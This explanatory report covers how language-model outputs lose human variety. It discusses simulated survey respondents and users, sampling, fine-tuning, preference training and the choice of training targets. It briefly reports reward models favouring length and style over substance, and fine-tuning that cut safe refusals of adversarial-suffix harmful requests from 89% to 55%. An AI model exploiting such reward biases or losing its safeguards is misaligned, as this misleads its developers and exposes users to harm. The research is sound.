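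Genre, prompt and model version probably account for some of the remaining disagreement. In scientific documents, where human authors already choose words precisely, Llama 3's rewrites did not spread common words more evenly. Models may also use fewer unusual words when asked to polish a text than when given a creative task. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers. It used longer words but, on most of their measures, a less varied vocabulary. Gude and colleagues found that the 2023 base models used a wider range of grammatical word classes, such as verbs that take a particular kind of clause, than journalists did, while the newer instruction-tuned models used a narrower range. This result does not show how many different words each model used.

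### Survey answers

Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer a survey as if it were a person of a certain age, income or political view. The model's average answer can be right even when its individual answers are not. Suppose half of a group rate their satisfaction at 3 out of 10 and the other half at 9. A model that always answers 6 matches the group's average but shows none of the disagreement within it.

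Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that synthetic answers came close to survey averages but varied less than human answers, according to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026). They also found that the links between people's characteristics and their answers were often wrong and sometimes reversed. For example, older people might be more satisfied than younger ones in a model's answers when the survey shows the opposite.

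A later, broader study, *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on seven social science datasets. It checked single answers, relationships between answers, and the order of events in people's lives. When given only a sparse description of each respondent, the models tended to reduce the real differences between people to a few simple types. Training on data from the relevant field improved results in preliminary tests.

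Models may also have seen the results of public surveys during training. *Beyond Averages* (2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010, in which Korean consumers chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models reproduced the pattern of preferences across promotions reasonably well, but not how much the number of packs people bought varied, including the unusually large purchases.

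Models can understate how much people differ and still preserve some of the pattern in those differences. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026), the models greatly understated the spread of well-being but largely preserved how that spread differed between social groups. The evidence is weaker for new questions. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested whether a model could predict which of 22 questions would divide people most. The rank correlation with the real survey was 0.31, below the threshold set in advance. Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey recovered the ranking, but the simulated respondents still agreed with one another too much.

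Given these results, simulated answers are a poor way to estimate how many people hold a minority opinion, even where the average looks right. How much variety is lost depends on the model, since one of the four small models that Skobelev and colleagues tested gave answers about as varied as people's before any fine-tuning.

### Conversation

Developers also have models play users, to test or train customer service agents without recruiting people. The most consistent fault of these simulated users is excessive politeness. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), words such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated users' turns and 19.9% of real users' turns. Simulated users also asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, and real users in 9.8%.

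Studies disagree about whether simulated users write longer turns than people. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports an average of 54.6 words per turn for a standard simulator and 9.2 for people, whereas *Lost in Simulation* found similar lengths. Differences in the simulators' instructions probably explain part of the disagreement. When *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gave the simulated users more realistic personas, their average fell to 11.4 words. Their average overlap with real users across 19 features of behaviour rose from 56% to 79%. Results also depend on which people are studied. In *Lost in Simulation*, Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3% of turns, less than half the overall human rate.

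Simulated users avoid conflict. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that they hedged more and made more attempts to spare the other side embarrassment, while real users were more direct and emotional, especially about failed services or deliveries. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information at the start, stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes, and never expressed real frustration. Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, so a developer who tests only with simulated customers could overestimate an agent's success rate by as much as 14 percentage points.

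Human conversation is messier than simulated conversation. *TRACER* (2026) found that simulated users often lacked the typos, filler words and unfinished sentences of real customers. Information overload was another common reason for judging simulated users non-human, at 78% to 87% for the Gemini and Doubao models. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a language model rated human conversations only 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration. People often left their intentions unclear, answered too briefly, strayed from the topic or repeated themselves.

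### Wanted and unwanted differences

Whether these differences are faults depends on what the text is for. An assistant does not need to imitate typos or vague answers, but a simulated user does, because a chatbot must be able to recover from misunderstandings. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes this argument in support of simulators that reproduce grammatical mistakes.

Readers may also prefer some of the changes that models make. Miletić and Falk asked 20 researchers to compare 200 original passages with GPT-3.5's revisions, with two judging each pair. The researchers tended to find the revisions clearer (an effect size of 0.38) and more exciting (0.26), but showed no significant preference on trustworthiness. Miletić and Falk chose the pairs from those the model had changed most, so a typical edit might have a smaller effect. However, the model often removed references to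 other work.

The newer models make a similar trade-off when they avoid names and dates in news. Gude and colleagues suggest that this reflects caution about false statements. A paragraph without names cannot get them wrong, but it is less informative. Compressed survey answers have no such advantage when the purpose is to represent a population.

Fine-tuning on human text can remove most of the measured differences in style. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, compared GPT-4o's posts with 11,000 human posts from Twitter on 11 controversial topics, before and after fine-tuning the model on up to 2,000 unrelated human posts. They measured each difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that the feature is higher in the model's posts:

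| Feature | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Offensive language | −0.11 | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.60 for length means a randomly chosen model post is longer than a randomly chosen human post about 80% of the time. After fine-tuning, that falls to 54%. Hashtags were an exception, because the model went from using too many to too few.

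A classifier can sometimes distinguish model text from human text even when each feature closely matches, because it can also use unusual combinations of features. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on three social media platforms, using several methods to calibrate them to human posts. Even the best systems remained distinguishable from human users.

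Fine-tuning on human posts also removes differences that a developer may want to keep. GPT-4o originally used less offensive language than people, but after this training it used about as much. A developer who wants the human style without the offensive language has to filter the posts before training.

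## Which stage of training produces the gap

Base models write more like people than their post-trained versions do, so much of the gap in style must come from post-training. Some of it also comes from pretraining, which never fits human text perfectly, and from sampling settings, which discard part of what the model learned.

### Imperfect fitting

A model trained on a finite sample can end up with too little variety or too much. In the invented "Name a colour" example, people answer red 50% of the time, blue 30% and green 20%, so the collision probability, the chance that two people give the same answer, is 0.38. Suppose many models are each trained on a different sample of ten human responses, and each reproduces the shares in its sample exactly. Averaged across the models, every colour has the right probability, but each model overproduces the colours that happened to be common in its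 sample, so the average collision probability rises to 0.44. If training instead stops halfway between a uniform distribution and the human one, the model outputs red 42% of the time, blue 32% and green 27%. Its collision probability is 0.345, so its answers vary more than people's do.

Skobelev and colleagues combine both effects in one formula. If b(y) is the average model probability of a response minus the human probability p(y), then

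average collision ratio = 1 + [V + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y)] / C(p)

V measures how much the probabilities vary from one training run to another. V and the squared error can only raise the ratio. The last term is negative when the models give too little probability to the responses people favour. In the half-trained example, the squared error adds 0.012 to the collision probability and the last term subtracts 0.047.

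To test the formula, the researchers used two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 sample sizes. The models for one language started from random parameters, and those for the other started from a model that already favoured a few tokens. Some models produced too much variety and others too little, and more training data brought variety closer to the correct level.

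Large pretrained models probably spread too much probability across rare tokens. The loss becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to a token that occurs in the corpus, but it barely increases if the model gives a little probability to nonsense. Giving 1% of the probability to impossible tokens adds only about 0.01 to the loss per token, but over 300 tokens the model has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. Holtzman and colleagues found this problem in GPT-2 when they sampled from the full distribution.

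### Errors that build up within a response

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from preceding text that people wrote. When it generates a response, the preceding text also includes its own earlier tokens, along with any mistakes in them. The resulting loss of performance is called exposure bias. One odd token can make the text unfamiliar to the model, which makes another odd token more likely, and the response may drift further from anything a person would write.

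The training objective does not cause the gap, because its ideal solution is the distribution of the training text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument, and *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) likewise derives the standard procedure directly from maximum likelihood. A perfect model would therefore have no exposure bias, and the dispute is about how much exposure bias harms imperfect models.

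He et al. found that a language model continues its own text almost as well as human text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, then gave it a short prompt followed by an opening of 20 to 60 tokens, written either by a human or by the model, and had it continue. Human openings improved automatic scores for the next 20 tokens by about 1% at most, and the advantage didn't grow with the length of the opening. Human raters saw a difference of about 1% in quality and 3% in how well the text fitted its context. Shuffling the words of a human opening lowered one score by 6% to 10%, but the harm shrank as the model kept writing.

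Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion using a result from imitation learning, the study of how a program learns by copying an expert. If the average error per token is ε on human openings, the total error over T tokens lies between Tε and T²ε. At the lower limit, errors don't build up, and at the upper limit, each error causes errors in every later token. The researchers had the smallest GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings up to a length of 512 tokens. Because the human distribution is unknown, they used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia in its place. At temperature 1, the total error was 39% above the lower limit.

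The paper describes this growth as nearly quadratic, but the worst case for 500 tokens would be 500 times the lower limit. The stand-in may also inflate the result, because it is itself a language model whose probabilities may be unreliable after GPT-2's mistakes, and because any drift from an encyclopaedic style counts as an error. However, He and colleagues tested openings of at most about 100 tokens, where slow accumulation would be hard to detect.

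Two studies of other tasks found larger effects in longer text. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), human ratings of a conventionally trained model fell sharply for long outputs, although its loss on human text hardly varied with length. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained image-and-text models to copy a larger model, then compared their total error after openings they were given with their total error after openings they wrote themselves. The difference grew as responses got longer, but it would also grow if the gap per token were constant, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

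*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the common simplification that every token carries the same independent risk of a fatal error. Under that assumption, a risk of 0.1% per token would give a 1,000-token response only a 37% chance of being free of errors. The paper rejects it partly because error rates sometimes fall as a response continues. It also points out that the most common answer among several samples is often more accurate than a single sample, which would be hard to explain if errors accumulated uniformly in every sample.

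The best recent evidence concerns factual accuracy. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) had models of several sizes write long factual responses and checked each claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% by the end, a relative increase of 14%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model deteriorates faster but is still far more accurate at the end. One unsupported claim also made the next more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

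Exposure bias therefore seems to have a minor effect on the fluency of short text but a substantial one on the accuracy of long text. It probably doesn't explain why responses resemble one another, since base models have it too and their responses are more varied. Developers can't detect it from the usual loss on human text. In the GPT-2 experiment, that loss correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on human openings, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text.

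### Sampling settings

Low temperature and truncation would create a gap even for a perfect model, and repeated training would compound the loss of rare responses.

The effect on real text depends on the method. Arora and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in GPT-2's continuations and in the human originals:

| Sampling method | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|
| Human text | 28,739 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 23,729 |
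| Top-p 0.94 | 22,582 |
| 100 most likely tokens only | 26,251 |
| Most likely token only | 7,833 |

Always choosing the most likely token eliminated most of the vocabulary, while top-p sampling removed about 5% compared with untruncated sampling. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each step increased the total vocabulary, so the total can be large even when sampling excludes rare tokens.

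Sampling settings reduce variety less than post-training does in the one study that allows a direct comparison. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled the base version of the open model Olmo 3 at two settings. Variety of meaning was 11% lower at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 than at temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. One SFT stage of the same model reduced it by 62%. But both settings alter the model's probabilities, so the full effect of sampling could be larger than 11%.

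### Fine-tuning on few authors

SFT moves the variety of a model's responses towards that of its training targets. When the targets were answers from thousands of survey respondents, training on more answers brought variety closer to the human level. With narrow targets, more training should move it further from that level.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the more closely a model fitted its fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were, and that adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They had models write stories that began "Once upon a time", used another model to label each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and measured variety by the entropy of the labels.

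Larger models fit such data more closely, which may explain why variety increased with size among the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models but decreased with size among the post-trained versions. But the post-trained versions had also gone through preference training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of SFT.

A small calculation shows why the number of authors matters. Suppose that N authors write equal shares of the targets for one kind of prompt. Two responses by the same author share an idea with probability 0.6, and two by different authors with probability 0.1. A model that fits these targets perfectly repeats an idea with probability

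0.6/N + 0.1 × (1 − 1/N)

The collision probability is 0.35 for two authors and 0.125 for twenty, compared with 0.1 for a large population. With two authors, even perfect training produces a collision ratio of 3.5. A source model that writes all the targets counts as one author, however many responses it supplies.

A model's habit can sometimes be traced to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno linked a recurring story about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

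### What preference training aims for

Preference training starts from comparisons in which raters choose the better of two responses. A reward model turns these choices into scores. In the usual formula, raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model at the start of this stage:

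Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, write out the KL divergence and move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*. The objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*:

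π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO skips the separate reward model but fits a model of the same form.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%, A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, and β is 0.1. The odds of A start at 1.5 to 1. Training multiplies them by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so they rise to 11.1 to 1. The model then gives A about 92% of the time, and the chance that two of its answers match rises from 0.52 to 0.85.

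A reward difference of 0.2 corresponds to raters choosing A in only 55% of comparisons. Some raters may just have different tastes, but the reward model gives each answer a single score, and a small majority among raters becomes a large one in the model's output. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, the model would end up choosing A 65% of the time. The KL penalty can therefore preserve variety only if it is strong relative to differences in reward. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that, with common combinations of reward and penalty, the optimum is concentrated on a few answers. In practice, training may stop before it reaches that optimum.

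### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer text because it is familiar. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (not the *NoveltyBench* group) compared equally correct responses. Skobelev and colleagues report that raters in that study tended to favour the responses to which base models gave higher probability, a preference called typicality bias.

The formula for the optimum shows what it does. Suppose the reward is the true quality of a response, q(y), plus α times the logarithm of its reference probability:

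r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Substituting this into the formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference distribution to the power 1 + α/β. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and two equally good answers that start at probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%.

For one-token responses, a power of 2 has the same effect as temperature 0.5, which raised oak from 50% to 72% in the tree example. For longer text the two differ, because preference training changes the distribution over whole responses while temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising the temperature afterwards can't exactly undo the bias.

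Using more raters, or more careful ones, wouldn't remove the effect of typicality bias if they shared the same taste. But the bias only strengthens what the reference model already tended to write, so it can't explain habits that were rare before preference training.

### Rewards for length and formatting

Some of those habits may come from reward models that favour responses for how they look. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models on pairs of responses where the better one was known. FsfairX, a small open model, chose the better response 95% of the time when it was longer, but 78% when it was shorter. Its accuracy was 91% when the better response had more exclamation marks and 71% when it had fewer.

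A larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, had almost no length bias on this test, with accuracies of 97% and 96%. But on a second benchmark, which tests whether style outweighs substance, its accuracy fell from 93% when the better response was more elaborately styled to 52% when the worse response was, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then used the reward models to label training data for DPO, pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. After training, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote responses that were 11% to 28% longer on average. The reward model with the smallest length bias on the first test still lengthened the two models' responses by 11% and 18%. Longer responses may often have been better, or choosing the extremes of five responses may have magnified a weak preference. Testing a reward model's accuracy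 therefore isn't enough to predict how training with it will change response length.

Even a weak preference has a large effect when β is small. If a reward model adds 0.05 to a response's score for every extra 100 words, whatever they contain, and β is 0.1, each extra 100 words multiplies the odds of the response by 1.65.

### The Olmo 3 study

Few developers publish a model at every stage of its training, so most comparisons cover only a base model and its final version. Olmo 3 is an exception, and Karouzos and colleagues used it to measure what each stage removed. They compared 13 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from the same base model:

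- The Think line learned to reason before answering. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two source models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line learned to answer directly. Its SFT data had about 2.2 million examples from a broader range of sources, including several GPT models, and it went through the same later stages.
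- Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions.

The 15 tasks ranged from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. Each model gave 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and the researchers removed any reasoning before comparing the final answers. Their main measure of semantic diversity was the average cosine distance between the embeddings of responses to the same prompt. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

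| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, but their diversity fell at different stages. The Vendi score, which estimates how many responses are effectively different, fell from about 3.4 out of 16 to about 1.8. In some tasks, wording became more varied while meaning became more similar. In Think's stories, for example, an adjusted count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

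The averages hide large differences between tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Instruct lost 8% at SFT and 48% at DPO. On stories it lost 49% at SFT and 9% at DPO, and on contested questions it lost 65% and 11%. In both lines, open-ended writing lost more at SFT than at DPO.

Earlier studies often attributed the loss of variety to DPO. One cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, and *Mind the Gap* also found the steepest drop at DPO. The Olmo results suggest that DPO reduces variety only when some remains after SFT, which would explain the disagreement.

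RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because training changed the model less. A language model judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time. On school mathematics, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Their training also had no KL penalty and mostly used rewards that a program can check, so the 93% is weak evidence about reinforcement learning from human preferences.

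### Wrong answers and narrower right ones

A model can lose diversity simply by making fewer mistakes, since wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity twice, once among all 16 responses and once among the correct ones only. These are the results for three of the tasks:

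| Task | All responses, base | All responses, Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

On IFEval, diversity fell almost as much among correct responses as among all responses, so the model had mainly narrowed its range of correct responses. On HumanEval, most of the loss in diversity disappeared when the researchers counted only correct programs. They estimate that the narrower range of correct responses accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval.

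The HumanEval estimate is fragile. Measuring diversity among correct programs requires at least two correct programs for the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems even once in 16 attempts. Its figure is therefore based on at most 23 problems, probably the easiest ones. The Instruct model's figure covers many more.

Narrowing reduces the benefit of generating several answers and keeping the best or most common one. On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4.

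### How far the Olmo results reach

The comparison between the two full lines has a serious confound, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then, and training on the broader data raised it to 62%, which appears in the table as a loss of 38%. Nobody knows how much diversity would have remained if the same training had started from the base model.

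The two SFT sets differ in content as well as in number of sources. One contains long reasoning, and the other contains direct answers and calls to software tools. The results are consistent with the idea that training on text from few authors produces narrow models, but they don't separate that effect from the effect of content.

To test whether reasoning itself restricts the answers, the researchers made the Think models skip it. They conclude that diversity did not recover. Their detailed results support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. When summarizing one set of forum posts, the final model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply, so some of the added diversity may have been poor writing.

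All the losses are relative to the base model, because the study has no human responses. A base model makes many mistakes and often wanders off topic, so it may be more varied than people. In that case, part of the loss would bring the model closer to human responses.

### Finding the cause in one's own model

A developer who keeps a checkpoint from each stage can run the same test with a human baseline. Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts at temperature 1 without truncation, and the developer should compare results prompt by prompt, since prompts differ greatly in how much variety they allow. Each comparison below changes one likely cause:

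| Comparison | Cause that a large difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Base model continuing human openings, and continuing its own | Exposure bias |
| One checkpoint with unchanged probabilities, and with the settings used in practice | Sampling settings |
| SFT targets, and human responses to the same prompts | Targets from too few authors |
| Model after SFT, and its SFT targets | Imperfect fitting |
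| Model after preference training, and model after SFT | Preference data, reward model or a low β |

The developer can get answers from the base model by giving it a few example exchanges, and should then test the later checkpoints both with the same examples and in their normal chat format. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that the chat format itself can reduce variety, and a developer who tested the later checkpoints only in that format might mistake this reduction for an effect of SFT.

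If preference training is the likely cause, the developer can look for the reason in the reward model. They score many responses from the SFT checkpoint, then regress the reward on log probability, length and formatting among responses of similar quality. The coefficient of log probability estimates α, and 1 + α/β predicts how strongly typicality bias will sharpen the distribution. For DPO without a reward model, the developer can do a simpler check of whether the chosen responses are longer, more formatted or more probable than the rejected ones.

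The order of the stages makes it hard to tell which one produces the gap. A small drop in diversity at one stage, as with DPO in the Think line, may only mean that an earlier stage had left little diversity to lose. Running the same preference training from two SFT checkpoints, one with narrow outputs and one with broad outputs, would show whether preference training does little harm to diversity or only appears to because it comes after SFT has already reduced it.

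## Choosing human-written, teacher-written or self-written training targets

SFT makes a model's responses more like its training targets, so it matters who writes them. For the same prompts, a developer can use responses written by people, by another model, or by the model being trained. Targets from many human authors bring the most human variety, but training on them can damage abilities the model already has. Self-written targets usually do less damage, but they also do less to correct the model's faults.

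### What each kind of target changes

A language model computes a score for each candidate token, then converts the scores into probabilities. One SFT step pushes each score up or down in proportion to

share of the token among the targets − the model's current probability

Take Model 1 from the colour example, which answers red 80% of the time, blue 15% and green 5%, while people answer 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose a source model answers 90%, 7% and 3%. These are the average pushes on Model 1's scores:

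| | Human targets | Source model's targets | Its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0 |
| blue | +0.15 | −0.08 | 0 |
| green | +0.15 | −0.02 | 0 |

Training on human-written targets corrects the model's excess of red, while training on this source model's targets makes it worse. Training on the model's own responses has no effect on average, because each colour appears in them as often as the model predicts. Any average effect of self-distillation therefore comes from selecting among the responses or adding a hint.

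Selecting among a model's own solutions may, by itself, add very little. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 83 competition problems many times. Fine-tuning the model on the solutions that reached the majority answer raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 66.5%.

The same formula shows a drawback of human targets. The push on a target token is only 0.1 if the model already gives it a probability of 0.9, but 0.99 if the model gives it 0.01. A simple, correct human answer can still contain many low-probability tokens, because the person phrased or laid out the answer differently from the model. All of a model's abilities share the same parameters, so large changes for one prompt can worsen responses to others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *MIXSD* (2026) attributes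 much of the forgetting in SFT to such improbable targets.

### Rewriting human answers

An early remedy was to have the model put each answer into its own words. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this in four steps:

1. They put the prompt and the original answer into a template, which called the answer a reference and asked the model for its own response.
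2. The model wrote a new response with the reference in view.
3. Where a program could check the result, it did. In mathematics, if the final answer didn't match the original, they kept the original text as the target.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the new responses, with the reference removed from the prompt.

The model was Llama 2 7B Chat. These are its scores, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on examples of function calls (structured requests to other software):

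| Test | Before | After original answers | After rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |

The model learned the new task about equally well from both sets of targets, but only the original answers made it worse at mathematics. The programming result is weaker evidence because the fall from 13.4% to 9.8% amounts to six problems out of 164.

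Fine-tuning on the original GSM8K solutions also reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, from 89% to 55%. Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions reduced it to 66%, so rewriting prevented only about a third of the loss.

General helpfulness also fell. GPT-4 judged it by comparing the model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The original Llama won 66% of these comparisons. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of responses written by a software company's employees, reduced this to 22%, and fine-tuning on Alpaca, which the older OpenAI model had written, reduced it to 28%. With rewritten targets, the figures were 62% and 65%. Text from another model can therefore differ as much from the learner's own text as human text does. Some of the recovery may reflect the bias of model judges towards text like their own.

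### A model as its own teacher

Newer methods train on probabilities as well as text. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a learner that sees only the prompt to match a teacher that also sees an expert's demonstration. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the learner. The learner writes the response, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for every token in it.

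The learner thus trains on its own text, including its mistakes, unlike in ordinary SFT. The targets also stay close to what the learner would have written. On a tool-use task, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT. The teacher solved every problem, compared with 42% for the same model without demonstrations. The demonstration contains the answer, which makes this score less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid.

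To test whether self-distillation could add facts, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly after ordinary SFT and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 80% and 98%. Training with self-distillation took about four times as long as with SFT.

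The choice of training targets also depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On science questions, self-distillation scored lower than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher at 7 billion parameters and seven points higher at 14 billion.

In a later comparison, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters all learned new tasks less well with the method than with SFT. Their accuracy, averaged over four tasks, was 2 to 29 points lower. After training on tool use, three of the four kept more of their earlier abilities than under SFT, by 2 to 3 points. One of those three was Llama 3.1 8B, but its tool-use accuracy had fallen from 53% to 35%, so something had gone wrong in its training, and a model that learns little can be expected to forget little. Two of the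 four were base models, which are probably worse at following a demonstration.

Zhu and colleagues propose computing the teacher's probabilities along the expert's answer instead of the learner's own, which requires no new text during training. Their method beat SFT on the new tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average, and after tool-use training the model kept slightly more of its earlier abilities than it did with SFT. The method raises the probability only of alternatives the model already favoured, so it can't replace collecting several human answers.

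*MIXSD* goes further in keeping targets probable. One copy of the model sees the new fact and another doesn't. At each position, the target token comes from the uninformed copy with probability λ and from the informed copy otherwise. With λ at 0, the informed copy writes everything, which is close to the rewriting method of 2024. The researchers taught three Qwen3 models invented facts, then tested recall of those facts and average performance on five unrelated benchmarks. Each cell gives recall first and the benchmark average second, both in per cent:

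| Targets | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Fixed answers (SFT) | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the learner's text | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| Informed copy only (λ = 0) | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| Half from each copy (λ = 0.5) | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |

In the two larger models, all three kinds of self-distillation preserved more than SFT did. In the smallest model, two of them did more damage than SFT, which fits the earlier finding that small models make poor teachers. Mixing in uninformed tokens helped in the smallest model, although it somewhat reduced recall in the 4B model.

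Part of the damage from SFT may be a change in how the model answers more than a loss of ability. The 4B model's score on school mathematics fell from 93% to 23%, but its programming score fell only from 86% to 85%. Training on bare factual answers may have taught it to skip the working that mathematics needs. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Olmo 3 7B Think on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31% to 24%, while self-distillation kept most of the length and raised accuracy to 44%.

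### Keeping the targets and limiting the drift

A developer can also reduce forgetting without changing the targets. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer correctly and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Without the new facts in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

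Their remedy adds a KL penalty to the usual loss. After one pass through the known facts, they saved a copy of the model and then penalised departures from that copy's token probabilities. Accuracy on the old facts now fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. This is self-distillation in the sense that the model's earlier probabilities serve as targets, but the model writes none of the text.

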